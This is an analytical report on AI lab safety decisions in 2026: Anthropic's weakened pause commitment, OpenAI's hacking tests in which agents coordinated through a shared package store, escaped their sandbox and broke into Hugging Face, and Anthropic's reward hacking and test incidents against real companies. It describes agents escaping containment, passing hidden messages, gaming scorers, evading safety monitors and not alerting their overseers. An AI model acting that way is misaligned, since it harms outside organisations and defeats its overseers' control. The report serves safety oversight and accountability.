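|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4 + 2 = 6% | 0.8 × 10 = 8% | Stay |
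| Replacement is less likely (q = 50%) | 4 + 2 = 6% | 0.5 × 10 = 5% | Leave |
| It speeds up the race more (a = 5 points) | 4 + 5 = 9% | 0.8 × 10 = 8% | Leave |
| It is only slightly safer (c = 7%) | 7 + 2 = 9% | 0.8 × 10 = 8% | Leave |

Changing any one of the three assumptions can reverse the answer. With the other two at their starting values, the developer should leave if its chance of replacement is below 60%, if it adds more than 4 points to the risk from others, or if its own risk is above 6%.

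Nobody knows the real values, but there is some evidence about each. Anthropic has large, well-funded competitors that would welcome its customers, so replacement is plausible. It is less certain that they would use those customers' money less carefully than Anthropic does.

Amodei concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but he thinks Anthropic makes up for this by encouraging a "race to the top", in which rivals copy responsible practices to win customers and staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in that practice. There is some evidence for this kind of influence. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar risk policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and OpenAI matched Anthropic's offer to admit evaluators.

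Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a leader encourages its rivals to race towards powerful AI as well as to adopt better practices, and that a company can set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that a company in second place can have some influence this way, though less than the leader. Suppose the 2 points in the starting case are 5 points from speeding up the race minus 3 from good influence. If the developer stayed slightly behind the leader, it might add only 1 point by speeding up the race and still remove 2 by its example. The total risk would then be 4 + 1 − 2 = 3%, lower than if it led or left. The replacement argument can therefore justify staying in business without justifying an attempt to be first.

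Whether the third assumption holds, that the developer really is much safer, depends partly on the developer itself. Every precaution it drops to keep up with rivals brings its risk closer to that of the company it fears would replace it. Each developer can also believe that the others are worse, but if they all claim to be the most careful, most of them must be wrong.

The argument also doesn't excuse leaving out a precaution that takes little effort. In 2023, Anthropic promised to monitor internal uses of ASL-3 models, including training and safety tests, for "unexpected attempts by AI systems to take real-world actions", and to respond promptly to alarms. In February 2026, its goals still included setting up central records of all its critical development work and using AI to search them for problems.

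### Four readings of the gap

The simplest explanation for why Anthropic gave up its strongest promise to stop, despite expecting such severe dangers, is that its leaders believed their warnings but thought that stopping alone would do more harm than good. Version 3.0 fits this explanation, since it still promises to delay in the two situations where waiting would not hand the lead to a careless rival. Anthropic has also made sacrifices. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, the company was holding back a model at about the time it withdrew its duty to do so, and before the embarrassments of July. But this is Amodei's own account, written months later.

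Competition may also have constrained Anthropic less than it suggested. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that by September Anthropic was winning the commercial race, with two consecutive profitable quarters and a planned share listing. That position makes it easier to wait. Anthropic might still lack a "significant lead" under its policy, which requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, but Anthropic itself judges whether it has one.

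Motivated reasoning could produce the same decisions without anyone lying. People tend to find arguments convincing when they benefit from the conclusion, and each of Anthropic's three reasons led to a less binding promise. Karpf notes that the company was boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. In the January essay that Quartz discussed, Amodei called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap". Motivated reasoning is hard to prove, because a sound argument can also be profitable.

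The best protection against normalisation is a stopping rule written in advance. Thiokol's figure for maximum erosion might have served as one, and Anthropic's 2023 policy contained one. Under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic's experts write an argument about a model's risks, separate internal reviewers criticise it, and the chief executive and another senior official decide whether it is good enough. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe AI was possible, but Mowshowitz objects that he doesn't explain how the company would find this out. Anthropic can reply that its old tests gave ambiguous results, and that a fixed rule is only as reliable as the measurement it depends on. Those are good reasons to improve the measurement or set a more cautious threshold, but they don't explain why the company should have more discretion to continue.

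*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a personal blog, gives the harshest reading, that the warnings are advertising. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, and 11 days later Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The post argues that nobody outside the company could check the original date or the new one, and that Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month in the documents for its share sale. It accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because a false statement in those documents would carry legal risk. Amodei replies that no incident prompted the delay and that staff used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems.

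Insincerity is a poor explanation of the policy's history. A cynical company could have kept its popular promise and defined the higher safety levels so loosely that it never had to pause. Anthropic says it considered making the levels easy to meet but decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose. Instead, it withdrew the promise openly, which let critics compare the new text with the old. It has also let in outside evaluators. The Straits Times reports that one of them, METR, published a worrying finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Cynicism could still explain how the company times or words particular announcements.

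None of these three readings accounts for the disagreement among Anthropic's staff. The gap may partly reflect who wins each argument. Version 3.0 acknowledges that safety work sometimes requires sacrifices from several parts of the company and can conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace* reports that days before the September essay, Anthropic researchers warned publicly that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

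Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, the month of the revision. He wrote in a public letter that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, for himself and for the organisation, to let values govern actions, and that people there constantly faced pressure to set aside what mattered most. This is first-hand evidence of a gap between beliefs and conduct, and it suggests that the gap came more from pressure than from deceit. But he did not connect these observations to the pause commitment or to any particular test. People who resign are also likely to be unhappier than those who stay, though those who stay usually have a financial interest in the company's success.

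Anthropic responds to worries about dissent by saying that staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and that it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. The reporting system covers breaches of the policy, so an employee who thinks the policy itself is too weak has to persuade the leadership, go public or leave.

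## OpenAI's cyber tests and the Hugging Face intrusion, May to July 2026

OpenAI could probably have prevented the intrusion at Hugging Face by keeping its hacking tests switched off in early July until it had isolated them properly. It would not have had to pause a whole generation of models. In the nearly seven weeks before the intrusion, its staff noticed signs of trouble at least three times, and each time the work continued or soon resumed.

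The fullest account is OpenAI's technical report, published in August 2026. Investigators reconstructed much of it from logs after the event, so it includes many things that nobody at the company is known to have noticed at the time.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Left a first note in the package store, asking for a missing file | Nothing on record |
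| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | Around this time, a team saw an agent using the notes and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store and scanned the network | Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and knew about the notes |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the store until it stopped working | Responders found evidence of the takeover |
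| 8 July | Reached the internet again and started new message boards | Nothing on record |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Nothing on record |
| 19–20 July | Took control of part of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert led staff to stop the test and find the link to Hugging Face |

### Late May: a team sees the notes

The first signs appeared on 8 May, in training rather than in a hacking test. OpenAI had unintentionally given an agent an impossible task, which was to fill in a spreadsheet using online files after OpenAI had blocked its internet access. The agent kept trying and eventually attempted to break into the package store, one of the few systems it could reach. Four days later, an agent that lacked a scientific data file left a note in the store asking for a copy. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the store as a message board. They could post notes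 without hacking the store because OpenAI had given them a shared login.

By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the store. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed the forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not said which team this was, whether it told anyone, or whether anybody considered stopping the training.

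Halting a training run can waste expensive computing time, but OpenAI had a less expensive option. In July, it removed the shared login from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable parts of the store within about two days. The same repair in May might not have lasted, since agents later found a way to leave notes without logging in, but it would have made somebody responsible for the problem more than five weeks earlier.

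The delay mattered because the model that later drove the intrusion was still in training, and part of that training took place while the message board and the route to the internet were available. OpenAI calls the model Internal Model 1. It was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, trained to be persistent and to work with other agents.

Training could also reward this kind of behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original and received a high score, which made similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI later found that agents probed forbidden systems more often as one of the model's training runs went on. Each rewarded break-in could make the model more likely to attempt another, so the shuttle is a misleading comparison here, because a leak on one flight did not make the joint more likely to leak on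 the next.

### 27 June: advice to carry on

The alert of 27 June gave OpenAI's security staff firmer evidence, and they established that the scanning came from ExploitGym and that agents were using the package store to exchange messages and reach other machines. They apparently missed a more serious breach, in which agents had taken administrator control of the store the day before. OpenAI mentions no discovery of this until 5 July.

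OpenAI has not published the on-call staff's reasons for advising that the test could continue. They may have thought the alert showed the test was working, since ExploitGym asks agents to attack software. They may also not have known that another team had seen the message board a month earlier. Either would help explain the advice, but both are guesses.

It is also unclear who had the final say on whether to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff "determined" that it did not need to stop. OpenAI says they "advised" this, so someone else may have decided. The company has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run, and in August it was still building a tool to halt all tests of a given type across the company. Without that tool, staff halted tests on 19 July but did not completely block new ones until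 the next day.

Stopping would have delayed testing by some days. OpenAI has not said how many, but its interruption of the tests in early July lasted two to three days. Suppose, with invented figures, that a halt loses three days of work and an escape loses the equivalent of 300 days through investigation, repairs and paused research. Halting is then worthwhile if the chance of an escape is above 3 ÷ 300, or 1 in 100. Staff who saw a 98% chance of no escape would still be wrong to let the test run. Counting the harm to outsiders would lower the threshold.

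### 5 to 7 July: repair and restart

The test continued for another week. Agents used their control of the store to run commands on it and share the results, and late on 4 July their traffic brought it down. Responders investigating the outage on 5 July found an unauthorised user and other signs that someone had taken over the store. They opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC and had a rebuilt store running within five and a half hours. On 6 July, OpenAI reported the flaw that had allowed the takeover to the store's supplier.

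OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By six minutes past midnight on 8 July, agents were on the internet again.

The restart is harder to defend than the advice of 27 June. By then, responders knew that the store had contained a flaw that could give an intruder full control. The tests had already stopped, so nobody needed the authority or nerve to interrupt them. OpenAI could simply have withheld approval for a restart until the agents no longer depended on a shared service with an outside connection. It has not said who approved the restart or what evidence they asked for.

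In OpenAI's defence, its staff had fixed the flaws they knew about, and there was some evidence that the repair worked: three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt store failed on 6 July. OpenAI does not say who made these attempts or whether responders knew of them. But three failed attempts are little reassurance when the next test will involve thousands of agents trained to keep trying.

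### What the leaders did not know

OpenAI's main explanation for its July response is one sentence in the technical report. The company wrote that the existence of the message board and "the significance of the inter-agent communication activity" were not apparent at that time to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

Other staff knew about the message board. One team had seen an agent using it in late May, and the responders of 27 June had described the test as using one. Eight days later, the people in charge of incident response still did not know about it. Either the information had not reached them or it had reached them in a form they did not recognise, so they had not simply underestimated a known danger.

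They treated the takeover as a security problem, so they closed the flaw, replaced the logins and rebuilt the store. Those steps work well against an intruder who relies on stolen passwords, but they do much less about agents that will start again the next day with the same training and the same unsolvable tasks. The rebuild erased the old message board as a side effect, but agents began another on 8 July.

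Communication between agents also makes a remaining flaw more dangerous. Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. If they can't communicate, one gets out on average. If they share what they find, there is about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that at least one succeeds and all the others can follow, so the average number of escapes rises to about 630. A leader who knew about the message board would therefore have had a strong reason to demand more than fixes for particular flaws.

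In describing its planned reforms, OpenAI wrote that misbehaviour by agents does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take experts from several teams. This may explain how the information got lost. Researchers might have seen the notes in May as an oddity of training, while security staff might have seen the scanning in June as suspicious network traffic, so neither group would have had all the information. Nothing OpenAI has published shows anyone deciding to keep the message board from its leaders. On the eve of the Challenger launch, by contrast, Stanley Reinartz knew of the engineers' objections and decided not to tell his superiors.

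The explanation is also convenient, since it attributes the failure to communication rather than to leaders' judgement. OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August that differ slightly on this point. In the technical report, OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter post for the public, it writes "should have". It also admits there that weaknesses in how it responded to early warnings and passed them on contributed to the incident.

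### 8 to 21 July: intrusion and discovery

After regaining internet access, agents found Hugging Face users' login details openly available online. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these and unknown flaws to enter the company's internal systems and copy private code and data. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

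According to the outside review by Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, and two METR staff members, about 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack. Most had already worked out how to generate the answers. They believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer, and they searched Hugging Face for clues about how to fool it. OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the intrusion could not have improved their scores.

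Some agents refused to take part, but Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reports that investigators found only a handful that considered alerting OpenAI, and none that did. Staff therefore had to rely on their own monitoring.

OpenAI already had programs that read a model's written reasoning and flagged signs of misconduct. They covered many training runs and most of the company's internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, because the company has since improved its monitoring and learned what to look for. Still, the test could have measured the models' ability just as well with such a monitor running. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune that he didn't know why developers failed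 to analyse agents' logs, a step that sounded to him like "101 of agent monitoring" (*OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*, 2026).

The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* recounts that Hugging Face detected the attack itself and disclosed it on 16 July, blaming an "autonomous AI agent system". OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. Some OpenAI staff knew that agents had broken out of bounds in late May, and others knew that agents in a hacking test had done so in June. There is no record of anyone at OpenAI suggesting on 17 July that they search the logs to check whether it had happened again, and ExploitGym kept running.

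The alert that ended the test, about unusual use of logins inside OpenAI, came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 entries in a store of passwords and keys and took control of an underlying machine. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face logins among files that the agents had saved elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion into its own systems, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concluded that OpenAI's monitoring had been inadequate because the company did not learn of the breach for about a week.

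When OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July, it described the test environment as "highly isolated" and emphasised that the models had found a previously unknown flaw. It did not mention the message board, the alert of 27 June or the takeover of the store. The investigation was only days old, so the omission may not have been deliberate. But readers of that first statement would reasonably have thought the intrusion came without warning.

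### The employees' emails

On 29 September 2026, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the intrusion, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the Indian newspaper DT Next's reprint of the article, executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said no additional security measures followed.

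The reporters saw messages in which the employees raised their concerns, but the extract in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) leaves it unclear whether they also saw the executives' answer in writing. The claim that nothing changed comes from the employees, who are unnamed because they did not have permission to speak publicly. The article does not date the emails or identify the executives or the tests.

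Employees also told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many day-to-day security decisions. The newspaper did not report that either man answered the emails.

Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, replied that the company was committed to safety, took reports of security problems seriously and had internal channels for raising them. He added that it recognised "a need to move faster" on security and had slowed some of its AI development. In his published comments, he neither confirmed nor denied the exchange about release dates. The New York Times disclosed in the article that it is suing OpenAI over copyright.

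If the account is accurate, the employees had identified the protection that OpenAI later said would have caught the agents in time, and executives knew it was missing but did not add it because of a deadline. That would be much stronger evidence of production pressure than anything in OpenAI's own reports.

Deadline pressure has limits as an explanation. Internal Model 1, which did most of the damage, had no release date, so testing it quickly would not have brought a product out sooner. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did sell, took the same test and played a smaller part in the intrusion. Because both models ran in the same test environment, a deadline for Sol could still have left Internal Model 1 without monitoring, but nobody has published evidence that this happened.

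In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) blamed greed and called for OpenAI to replace its management. Marcus is a long-standing critic of the industry, and the reported exchange does not show that greed was the motive. Executives could have wanted to meet a release date for many reasons, including a sincere belief that the tests were safe enough.

Outside security researchers described similar treatment. In July, the firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey responded that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths to demonstrate the weakness. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. This episode concerns a different part of OpenAI's security, but an annoyed first response can discourage people from reporting the next problem.

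### What the outside reviewers could examine

The review by METR and Redwood is the best independent evidence about what the agents did, but it contains very little about what OpenAI's managers decided. The three reviewers spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files, along with about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. This was far too much to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

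The review's stated period is longer than the 7 to 13 July that Forlini reported. It starts on 26 June, so it includes the on-call staff's advice of 27 June. However, virtually all the agent records the reviewers read date from 7 July or later, and the review deals only briefly with earlier events. Its scope excluded the incidents in training in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI's investigation and planned remedies. The reviewers did not see the company's technical report before it was published and did not check its claims.

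OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the review, except a general description of the review's scope and terms. The reviewers wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise. METR took no payment but used free access to OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. In a footnote, the reviewers acknowledged that some of their drafting and editing choices were influenced by knowing that a harsh review might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, but they stood by their conclusions.

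So no outsider has published a check of OpenAI's account of 27 June or of the restart on 7 July. Staff may also now find it harder to help with one. Around 1 October, OpenAI dismissed two employees who had investigated the intrusion, including METR's technical contact. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes a letter in which the two denied wrongdoing and warned that such dismissals discourage openness. OpenAI maintains that they mishandled sensitive information and denies punishing anyone for raising safety concerns, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

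### Was it a rare combination of events?

OpenAI attributes the models' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. The company also stresses that it had tested the sandbox beforehand and that agents got out through previously unknown flaws.

A combination of conditions is rare only if the conditions are rare and largely independent. Three independent conditions that each hold in one run out of 20 will all hold in one run out of 8,000. If the design of the test guarantees two of them, all three will hold in one run out of 20. ExploitGym was close to the second case. Its creators had warned that some of the tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI had trained Internal Model 1 to persist and given some agents unusually large allowances for reasoning.

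The third condition was not new either. Agents had been exchanging messages since May, and some staff knew it. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated training task also used exposed logins to create files on Hugging Face's public site. OpenAI found no connection between this incident and the July intrusion, and it is not clear that anyone noticed it at the time. But it shows that agents could arrive at the same kind of behaviour more than once.

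Technical surprise still explains part of what happened. The flaws were new, and OpenAI's staff had no earlier example of hundreds of agents organising an attack together. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of its kind. In late May, a competent team could have seen the notes without imagining that outcome. By 7 July, however, OpenAI knew that the store had contained one previously unknown flaw and that someone had used it to take control. OpenAI could then have allowed for the possibility of another flaw, even though it could not have predicted the flaw itself.

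### How far the record fits Vaughan's sequence

The sequence that Diane Vaughan found at NASA begins with a danger signal and ends with a formal acceptance of the risk and a safe outcome. At OpenAI, responders recognised and reviewed at least two danger signals, on 27 June and 5 July, but the record contains no formal acceptance of the risk and no safe outcome.

When NASA accepted the O-ring damage, it left waivers, review papers and signatures. OpenAI has published no document in which anyone accepted the risk that agents would leave their sandboxes. The closest equivalents are the advice of 27 June and the unexplained approval of the restart. There is also no evidence that anyone argued in July that the tests were safe because the June incident had done no harm outside the company. Such documents may exist, since OpenAI decides what to publish, but a company moving quickly may also never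 write them.

Under normalisation, staff should also become calmer as a problem recurs, but OpenAI's staff did more each time. They took no known action in May and investigated without stopping the test in June. In early July they shut the store down and repaired it, and on 19 July they ended the test. The warning signs were also getting worse, so this is not strong evidence against normalisation. Staff could have grown used to minor misbehaviour and still reacted to a major takeover.

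The greater difficulty is that different people at OpenAI saw different signals. At NASA and Thiokol, much the same engineers and managers reviewed the joint for years and compared each new burn with the last. A group can come to accept a recurring problem only if its members know that it is recurring. OpenAI's incident-response leaders did not know about the earlier messages, so they could not have come to accept them as normal.

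A weaker kind of normalisation may still have affected the researchers. OpenAI describes reward hacking as a constant problem, but adds that developers sometimes want an agent to find shortcuts. Staff who see models probe and cheat every day could easily treat one more case as routine, which would help to explain the silence after late May. To test this, investigators would need to know how the team described what it saw and whether it had reported similar behaviour before.

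### Pressure, belief or choice

The emails that The New York Times described are direct evidence of production pressure, though they predate the decisions of June and July by an unknown length of time. The quick restart could also reflect that pressure, or just engineers' common habit of restoring broken services quickly. Joshua Saxe of the security firm Abundant Security, speaking as an outsider, told the newspaper that OpenAI had "focused more on beating its competitors than securing its infrastructure". Nobody has traced a decision about ExploitGym to the actions of a particular rival.

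There is better documentary evidence of a gap between beliefs and conduct. OpenAI published warnings about AI models' hacking ability and put several layers of protection around the models it sold. It then ran a more capable model internally with fewer protections, no monitor reading its reasoning and no clear rule about who could stop a test. OpenAI had a plan for responding to AI safety incidents, but it only began adding a procedure for models that act against their developers' intentions after the intrusion. These facts describe the gap more than they explain it, because either haste or poor communication between teams could have produced it.

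The idea that OpenAI reasonably accepted the risk in return for safety knowledge explains why it switched off the filters that block hacking requests, but OpenAI has offered no such reason for leaving out the monitor.

Stopping on 27 June would also not have lost OpenAI much knowledge. Agents in separate sandboxes were supposed to work alone, so that each result would show what one agent could do. After responders found the agents exchanging messages, OpenAI could no longer be sure what the results measured. Data quality alone was a good reason to stop the run, fix the environment and start again.

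## Anthropic's training and outside tests, February to August 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview, one of its Claude models, after staff saw signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code and replies, even when nobody had mentioned one. It was also earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Staff went back to a copy saved before these behaviours appeared, changed the environments that had encouraged them and resumed training.

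Anthropic described this in its 31 August post, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during outside tests. So in the same months, the company gave up training time to deal with one hazard and overlooked another.

### The April freeze

Anthropic had been building tools to catch reward hacking since early 2025, when staff did not notice it in Claude Sonnet 3.7 until late in training. By 2026 these tools reviewed every training environment automatically, but a person still had to judge each environment they flagged. That spring, Anthropic's teams produced environments faster than the system could vet them, and faults appeared faster than staff could fix them.

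Staff also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because it may teach a model to hide its real reasoning from the people monitoring it. Staff traced the mistake to several faulty settings and found other problems in code that had become messy over time.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. Engineers rebuilt the software and the review process, while the people who had built the environments tested and repaired them. They flagged more than 10% of the environments then in use for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and faulty settings, so earlier reviews had either missed these problems or not yet reached those environments. They reinstated the flagged environments only after fixing them.

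The freeze is good evidence that Anthropic acted on its worries about training, because it required a sacrifice and came before any public embarrassment. But it was less than a pause, since Anthropic stopped changing the environments and did not say that it stopped training models in them.

### Why reviewers dismiss valid warnings

Anthropic found that in some cases human reviewers had dismissed valid flags as false alarms, and the flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company has not said how often this happened or why.

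Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 environments. It catches 90% of the flawed ones, but also wrongly flags 20% of the sound ones.

| Flawed environments | Valid flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| 20 | 18 | 196 | 8% |

With 100 flawed environments, a reviewer who dismissed every flag without looking would be right two times out of three. After a clean-up reduced the number to 20, the same reviewer would be right more than nine times out of ten. The monitor is no worse than before, but each flag is much less likely to be correct.

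A heavy workload makes this worse. If a careful check takes an hour, 270 flags will occupy one person for nearly seven weeks. If the company builds twice as many environments without hiring more reviewers, reviewers will have half as much time for each flag, and a hurried reviewer will tend to give the answer that is usually right.

Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag, which should catch more flaws but will also give reviewers more work. It also expects to work with the environments' owners to make the flags more precise. This would address the cause, since halving the false alarms in the example raises the share of flags that are valid from 33% to 50%.

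These dismissals resemble normalisation of deviance, except that Anthropic's reviewers decided there was no flaw, whereas NASA's managers agreed that hot gas was burning the O-rings and accepted it. To show that normalisation was at work, investigators would need evidence that reviewers became more willing to dismiss the same kind of flag as time passed without visible harm.

### An experiment with 80 flawed environments

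Anthropic suspects that flaws it failed to remove from training contributed to the break-ins. To find out what such flaws can do, its researchers trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 real environments. Models had exploited some of these during actual training runs, and reviewers had found the others exploitable. The researchers then tested the trained model in simulations where another AI model generated the result of every action. For comparison, they ran the same simulations on the model as it was before this training and on several publicly available Claude models.

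The trained model tried to break out of its simulated sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to the company and to outsiders. It also tampered with its scoring, repeatedly tried to evade safety monitoring, and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. None of the comparison models misbehaved to the same degree. In September, Anthropic published figures for one scenario, a simplified copy of the attack on Hugging Face. The trained model carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did.

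Comparing the model before and after training is most useful because it suggests that the training caused the difference. The result supports Anthropic's conclusion that a lot of reward hacking in training can make a model willing to take long series of harmful actions. It doesn't measure how much damage the flaws in Anthropic's ordinary training did. The researchers selected all 80 environments for being exploitable, whereas flagged environments made up a little over a tenth of the normal mix. The weaknesses in the Hugging Face simulation were also deliberately simple, and the 38% figure had a margin of error from about 26% to 52%.

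Claude Mythos 5, one of the eight production models with a perfect score, had already attacked real systems in an outside test. In another simulation, modelled partly on that incident, it took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Passing a test based on one accident therefore doesn't show that a model will pass a test based on another.

### Four incidents that nobody noticed

The outside tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a machine and find hidden information. The security firm Irregular built the test environments, using fictional companies as targets. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that everything was a simulation and that it had no internet access, but it did have access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, blamed "a misunderstanding between us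 and our evaluation partner". In September the company added a fourth incident, also in a test built by Irregular.

| Model | When it happened | What the model did | When Anthropic found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | Broke into outsiders' systems after being unable to abort its task | August |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | April or later | Broke into a company with the same name as its fictional target | 24 July |
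| Claude Mythos 5 | April or later | Published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 outside systems, and entered a security company's database | 24 July |
| Internal research model | April or later | Failed to reach its intended target, looked for others and broke into one company's application | 24 July |

Anthropic's July disclosure gives no exact dates for the incidents, but it places the earliest in April. Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure two days earlier, staff began searching old records on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day. The earliest had therefore gone unnoticed for at least 12 weeks. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins either.

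The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 test runs but missed others that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while collecting records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. If somebody had read the January record promptly, Anthropic would have had at least about two months to close the connection before the next known case.

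The runs produced many visible warning signs. In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, but the attack continued. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then reasoned that the internet it could see must be a simulation. Anthropic says the runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, long enough for someone watching to step in.

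Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live, but it generally ran automated reviews on a sample of records afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. The July search found six bad runs among 141,006. A random 1% sample would have had a 6% chance of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample a 47% chance. Anthropic has not said how large its samples were.

Normalisation can't explain these incidents on the evidence so far, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular reports that anyone saw them before July.

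### One layer of defence

With the models' safeguards reduced, the configuration of the test environment was almost the only layer of defence left, as Anthropic later admitted.

The prompts could have been a second safeguard, but their wording assumed the settings were correct. When the settings were wrong, the statement that the model had no internet access was false, and it gave the model a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise. The prompts also didn't list which systems the model was allowed to attack. An instruction to leave all other systems alone would still have applied after the settings failed.

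Even a clear instruction has limits in a test that lasts for hours. Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 incident with an added reminder to touch only the systems named in the task. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came just before its next action, but in only 40% when it came three steps earlier.

Neither Anthropic nor Irregular has named a person or team whose job was to check that the environment was sealed. Anthropic says that neither company knew about the open connection and that both could have done more to detect it. They could have tested every route to the internet beforehand, watched the runs live or read more of the records. In the scenario that led Opus 4.7 to a real company, the test machine had a direct internet connection, so trying to open one outside web page would have revealed the problem.

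The companies probably skipped the check because each assumed the other had closed the connection. Competition is a poor explanation because the check was so quick. Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That may produce better repairs, but it doesn't explain who should have done what.

The oversight is surprising because Anthropic was in the middle of a large security drive. In early April, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams paused work on most new features. Some researchers also left their usual work to help. The company set its own computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default, a protection that the outside tests lacked. It later acknowledged that the drive had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

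The drive focused on what Anthropic could lose, such as its models, its customers' data and its internal systems, none of which were in Irregular's test environments. Anthropic observed that a test can seem low-risk because its companies are fictional, even though the model can do real harm if it gets out. Chernobyl's staff had similarly treated their test as purely electrical.

This is evidence that Anthropic's warnings affected how it behaved. It moved staff and delayed products for security reasons months before the public knew about any break-in. But it did not apply the same thinking to tests on somebody else's computers.

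### One contractor and four rivals

On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular about the break-ins. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular told it two days later that OpenAI models had also reached the internet during supposedly isolated tests and broken into a real website. In early August, *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reported that a Meta model had exploited a security flaw at an outside company. Meta said it had learned of this from Irregular, according to *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, Antena 3's Romanian summary of CNBC reporting.

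*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Google, the last of the four developers to confirm a case, said in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. Irregular then said that all four developers' cases were part of the same issue.

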